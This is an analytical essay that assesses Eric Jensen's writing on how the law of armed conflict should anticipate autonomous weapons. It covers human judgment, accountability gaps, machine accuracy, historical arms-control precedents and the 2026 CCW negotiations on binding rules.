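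Jensen considers weapons that use artificial intelligence or machine learning to adjust their decisions, "but not weapons systems that are cognitive". He never says exactly which systems count as cognitive. A machine that could weigh a bridge against the lives of nearby families, or make the choice that paragraph 3 requires, might well qualify. If so, he has excluded the machines most likely to meet his argument's conditions. The exclusion also lets him avoid the question he raised in 2014 of when a weapon becomes an actor.

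### Must a person make the judgment?

The question of who "those who plan or decide" are will remain even if sensors improve. The ICRC, which Jensen quotes, answers that the rules require "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that any AI system must be designed and used in a way that lets combatants make those judgements. It also argues on ethical grounds that human agency and intention should remain part of any decision to use force.

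The legal argument is strong. Only people and the institutions they run can owe legal duties, so "those who" must mean people. A commander has to judge whether the civilian harm expected from an attack is excessive, which requires some idea of what the weapon will hit and who is likely to be nearby. If the weapon picks its target hours later in a place that has since filled with refugees, nobody has made that judgment about the actual attack. The machine's calculation cannot replace the commander's judgment, because the machine has no legal duty. The ICRC's 2026 call for new rules rests partly on the same concern.

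Jensen cannot easily reject the first step, because he too wants "those who plan or decide" to mean people when he explains who would be accountable. His best reply is that commanders have always relied on instruments and other people to carry out their duties. A commander could decide in advance that any radar of a certain type in a certain stretch of desert is a lawful target for the next hour. That is a human judgment about an attack, even though the weapon finds the radar. The same commander could not responsibly decide this about every armed man in a town for the next week.

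Both sides are partly right. Article 57 requires people to know enough about a coming attack to judge it, but they need not approve each strike as it happens. The time and territory this allows depend on the target and the surroundings, and Jensen's phrase "a particular analysis" does not specify the limit.

Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the difficulty that the rules are vague. Developers can train a system to recognize tanks by showing it pictures that people have correctly labeled "tank". To train it to judge proportionality, they would need examples labeled "excessive" and "not excessive", but the standard is deliberately imprecise, and experienced commanders may disagree. Without agreed answers, nobody can measure how often the system is right. Jensen's standard of the best possible application therefore works much better for identifying targets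 than for judging proportionality.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Opponents also argue that if a machine selects the target, nobody can be punished for a wrongful killing. Jensen replies that reading "those who plan or decide" broadly "leaves no accountability gap". That claim is too strong, and Heller, who shares Jensen's position on the weapons, does not accept it.

Heller traces the problem to the mental element of war crimes. A court can convict someone who intended the crime, knew it was virtually certain or, in some cases, recklessly risked it. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several police officers. If the programmer knew of the defect, a court could convict the programmer even though the military officer who activated the weapon knew nothing. But if nobody could have foreseen the error, Heller writes, "there will indeed be an accountability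 gap". A court couldn't convict the commander either, because commanders are liable only for crimes by their subordinates, and no subordinate has committed one.

Heller replies that human soldiers leave the same gap in accountability. A soldier who mistakes an ambulance for an enemy tank and destroys it is not guilty of a war crime. This gap would be a reason to oppose autonomous weapons only if they made more of these blameless errors than soldiers do.

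Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks this accepts too much. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), she argues that militaries often call something a mistake when the whole targeting process has failed. The analyst who estimates casualties can blame pressure from the commander, who can blame the estimate. AI adds programmers and data labelers to this chain. She points to aviation, where people kept blaming pilots for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. Courts could likewise convict an operator who had little real control, or convict nobody.

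Bo expects courts to ask more often whether people failed to supervise a system and what risks they could have foreseen. She says nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system. Jensen mentions another remedy, suggested by the law professor Laura Dickinson, in which a military investigates and disciplines its own people without having to prove criminal intent.

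The accountability argument is a good reason to adopt a new rule, but it does not prove that the law already contains one. Article 57 sets out the care people must take before and during an attack. It does not guarantee that someone will be criminally liable whenever the attack goes wrong.

### Are machines more accurate than soldiers?

The other large dispute is about what machines can do. Schmitt had already pointed out that people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American pilots flew past two US Army helicopters for a close look, mistook them for Iraqi ones, and shot them down.

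Heller argues more generally that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm. He rewrites the toy-gun story with a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently watched a friend die. In his version, the children are fifteen and their guns look real, and the soldier may well shoot them. A machine has no life to protect, so it could wait longer before firing.

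Heller also argues that distinction often doesn't require knowing what someone is thinking. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target, and surrender depends on visible acts such as raising one's hands. But he concedes that a person would be better than a machine at recognizing that children with realistic toy guns are playing. He also accepts that machines will struggle to judge proportionality in some settings, though he doubts that soldiers judge it any better.

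Heller does not think a human supervisor would help much. People tend to trust a reliable machine too readily, and no operator could follow a fast-moving swarm. He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose lawful targets and test the weapon before the battle, when they have time to think.

Jensen's evidence on machine accuracy is weaker than his evidence on human error. He cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product that recognized some types of weapon almost 95% of the time. Recognition software has improved since then, but neither test involved smoke, camouflage or an enemy trying to deceive the system. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) still describes better performance as something supporters argue these weapons could achieve.

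Bo challenges the comparison. States have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful, and militaries lack good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong. A test result is also weak evidence of how a system will perform in a place unlike its training data. Many states acknowledge that it is still difficult to train machines to recognize people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. The law forbids attacking these people, so a system that is excellent at finding fighters could still kill unlawfully.

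Bo's main objection is that armies mostly combine people and machines. People's assumptions enter the system through its data, for example when it treats frequent changes of phone number as a sign that someone is a fighter. The system then influences the people who use it. Bo cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets in Gaza. One source said that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

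This weakens Heller's comparison, because human and machine errors are hard to separate in such a system. It is also a problem for those who want the law to require a human decision. A person approved each of those bombings, so they would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval.

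## How was the article received, and has the law moved first since?

On June 19, 2013, before the journal printed his article, Jensen gave a lecture over Skype for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to human civilization. GCRI names ten people who attended, half of them its own staff. The others included James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whose book on artificial intelligence was about to be published, and a lawyer who had written on targeted killings.

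The group discussed what to do about weapons that the law was not ready for. Jensen said that updating the law would be difficult in the political climate of the time. Another option was for international bodies to interpret how existing law applies to future weapons, as the Tallinn Manual had done for cyber operations. Barrat suggested that professionals could meet and work out ways to reduce the risks themselves, as biologists did for gene splicing at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Asilomar is an awkward model for weapons, though, because engineers designing weapons for a government usually don't have the biologists' freedom to pause their own work.

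Later that year Just Security published Jensen's post on cyber issues. Ryan Goodman, one of its founding editors, added a note recommending the full article as a "great exploration of the next technological frontier". In the post, Jensen placed himself between lawyers who thought existing law could regulate cyber warfare without changes and those who wanted new laws.

Both responses were warm, but one came from a very small audience and the other from an editor introducing his own contributor. Neither is evidence that the article changed what any government did. A year after the article came out, Jensen returned to the idea of signaling and used it to reach a different conclusion.

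### The 2015 sequel

Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, argues that states should resist calls to prematurely ban or overregulate new weapons, because existing law already sets out how to develop them lawfully. He limits this argument to law, and accepts that there may be moral or political reasons to ban autonomous weapons and that these may prove decisive.

He also describes in more detail how signaling is supposed to work. A military lawyer compares the proposed design with the law and with earlier reviews of similar weapons, and passes any concerns to the developer, who can alter the weapon or abandon it. Once armies use the weapon, their practice informs later reviews. If the weapon has no precedent, the lawyer relies on general principles. Jensen cites the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which keeps people under the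 protection of "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. In 2014 he had worried about reviewers having only general rules to judge an unfamiliar weapon.

In 1899, when armies were still experimenting with balloons, delegates to the Hague Peace Conference considered a complete ban on launching projectiles from them because of the danger to civilians. They agreed instead to a five-year moratorium, which also covered "other similar new methods" and gave states time to study the technology. A second conference renewed it in 1907 until the close of a third, but Germany, Russia and France did not sign. The third conference never met because World War I broke out. The moratorium did not restrain the air forces of that war because it applied only if every belligerent had accepted it.

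Jensen concludes from this that a ban on an effective weapon will not survive a war, and that the delegates were right to choose a pause when they knew too little to justify a ban. The dates also suggest that restraint was easier to obtain early, a lesson he does not consider. States accepted the restriction when hardly anyone knew what aircraft could do, but by 1907 three major powers were no longer willing to sign. This favors the 2014 article over the sequel. However, the early restraint required little sacrifice, and states abandoned it when it would have required more.

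Jensen's submarine example counts against his argument. In 1921 the British delegate Lord Balfour called for a ban because he was sure navies would use submarines to sink merchant ships, but other states refused. A 1930 treaty instead required submarines to follow the rules for surface warships, so a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until the ship's passengers and crew were in a place of safety. Forty nations eventually agreed to this rule, but Jensen reports that both sides in World War II almost completely disregarded it. He still concludes that the principle of distinction "was capable of preventing" the atrocities Balfour foresaw, which may be true, although it did not prevent them.

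Jensen blames the failure on the rule's "lack of practical application" to submarines. That is a good explanation, and it matches the argument of his 2014 article that when states extend an old rule to a new weapon, they get a rule that nobody can follow.

Experts drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but states never adopted them, so only customary law governed bombing in World War II. Jensen writes of his historical cases in general that the warnings of catastrophe proved "ill-founded". That is hard to accept for World War II, when bombers burned Hamburg and Tokyo. In 2014, Jensen himself had cited the attacks on civilians in that war as a case where the law came too late.

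On nuclear weapons, he relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, which found no general ban. The court said it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use such weapons when its survival was at stake, so a weapon designer would learn little from the opinion. He acknowledges that the definition of "attack" is a problem for cyber weapons, yet he concludes that in all these cases the law "successfully signaled to nations how to best proceed".

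### The exception of blinding lasers

Jensen recognizes one clear case in which states restricted a weapon very early in its development. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

Jensen takes the example from Sean Watts, a law professor who wrote a companion article on why states manage to regulate some weapons and not others. By Jensen's account, Watts found that a weapon's novelty is one of the main predictors of whether states will regulate it, and that states now mostly "wait and see". Jensen also uses Watts's examples of the crossbow and early firearms to argue that rulers rarely give up a weapon that works well. The firearms example is doubtful. Jensen writes that Japan's attempt to get rid of firearms soon failed, and cites Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*,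 but Perrin argued nearly the opposite, that Japan largely did without guns for some two centuries. Historians have since questioned how far it did.

Armies gave up little under the laser protocol. They may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol doesn't cover blindness that results incidentally from a legitimate use. Autonomy would be much harder to give up. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and armies want it because an enemy can jam a radio link and people react slowly. The protocol therefore shows that states can prohibit a weapon early, but it is weak evidence of whether they would prohibit autonomous weapons.

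### Did Jensen change his mind?

The sequel's position on bans is consistent with Jensen's 2013 remarks about the crossbow. Together, the two articles can be read as a case for interpreting the law early without banning weapons early. The sequel gives some support to that reading, because it says signaling will also show when the law has to evolve.

But Jensen did reverse himself on whether states need to act early. In 2014 he gave signaling as his reason for adapting the law in advance. In the sequel, he quotes a sentence from the earlier article that begins "As the LOAC evolves to face anticipated future threats", then argues that the law gives adequate guidance largely as it is. He also observes that effective regulation of weapons "often requires time for them to be developed and employed", which is the reactive approach he had rejected a year earlier.

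### Have autonomous weapons spread?

Jensen expected in 2014 that autonomous weapons would become common and that states would not ban them. Like most people writing about these weapons, he treated them as still to come. The law professor Rebecca Crootof disputed that view in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), arguing that armies were already using them. Whether she is right depends largely on the definition of an autonomous weapon. If it is one that can select and strike targets by itself within limits that people set beforehand, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy already qualified.

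If Crootof is right, states had already missed their chance to make law before the simpler autonomous weapons arrived, though not before more capable ones did. Her point also implies that customary law could now develop, because the state practice it requires had begun. The states with these weapons were therefore in the best position to shape any custom.

By 2023, as Heller noted, armies had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in at least three conflicts. It is less clear how much such use has spread since. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa, but he counts drones in general as autonomous weapons, and people fly many of them by remote control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists, who have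 no reason to play down the problem, said in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely rolled out. Jensen's forecast was right about the direction, but twelve years later these weapons are still far from ordinary equipment.

The United States is preparing to use drones much more widely. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want it to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. The new command needs authorization from Congress, but the planners wrote that the defense secretary could delegate his existing authorities if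 Congress does not act. The command's mission covers "unmanned capabilities" in general, so many of its machines may never choose a target. Hegseth argued that cheap drones could defeat expensive weapons, as English longbows defeated French armor at Agincourt in 1415. Medieval armor owners made much the same observation when they objected to the crossbow.

The Pentagon is also rewriting its rules on autonomous weapons. The Biden administration replaced the 2012 directive in 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), summarizing a Washington Post investigation in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, wrote that the government had not published the update by late September.

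Anthropic, a supplier that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set limits by contract. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

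### Have states agreed on any rules?

Jensen's forecast that states would not ban autonomous weapons has held so far, although most states want binding rules. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in October 2026. The resolution isn't binding, and a state can vote for it without committing to a treaty.

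The detailed work took place under the CCW. In 2023 its parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. By September 4, 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate from that text. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

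Those 76 states had endorsed versions written before the experts' last session ended. On the final day, in a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards, 谭 reports, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that their users take ethics into account. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The two countries also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The group then agreed on the remaining text, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on September 5.

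These cuts are a bigger problem for Jensen's 2014 proposal than the failure to agree on a ban, because the lost passages were the kind of guidance he had asked states for. They set out, for designers and commanders, what a lawful system should be able to do and who should check its targets, without prohibiting autonomous weapons as such. Two of the leading military powers used their influence to remove them. The sentence on human review would also have largely settled the dispute over human judgment.

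The parties then had to decide whether to start negotiating at a review conference in Geneva, opening on November 16. A coalition of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol to follow that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the states against a timetable for binding rules. Britain did not support the Irish-led statement. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of armed conflict. Jensen took a similar position in 2015, relying on national weapons reviews and existing law.

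Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he follows the changes in the text closely.

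The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Friday afternoon's draft was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, adding further rules "where appropriate". Later versions replaced the protocol with an "instrument" that would contain both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" and the instrument would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions or restrictions.

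The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling its legal status. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026.

The Friday draft is the most useful one for judging Jensen's argument. It failed even though its main purpose was to spell out what existing law requires of a new weapon, rather than to prohibit the weapon early. But the draft was for a binding protocol, and a non-binding guide might meet less resistance. The Tallinn Manual avoided this problem because its experts did not need any government's consent.

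Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines did so in 1997, after the CCW had produced only restrictions. They got a treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it.
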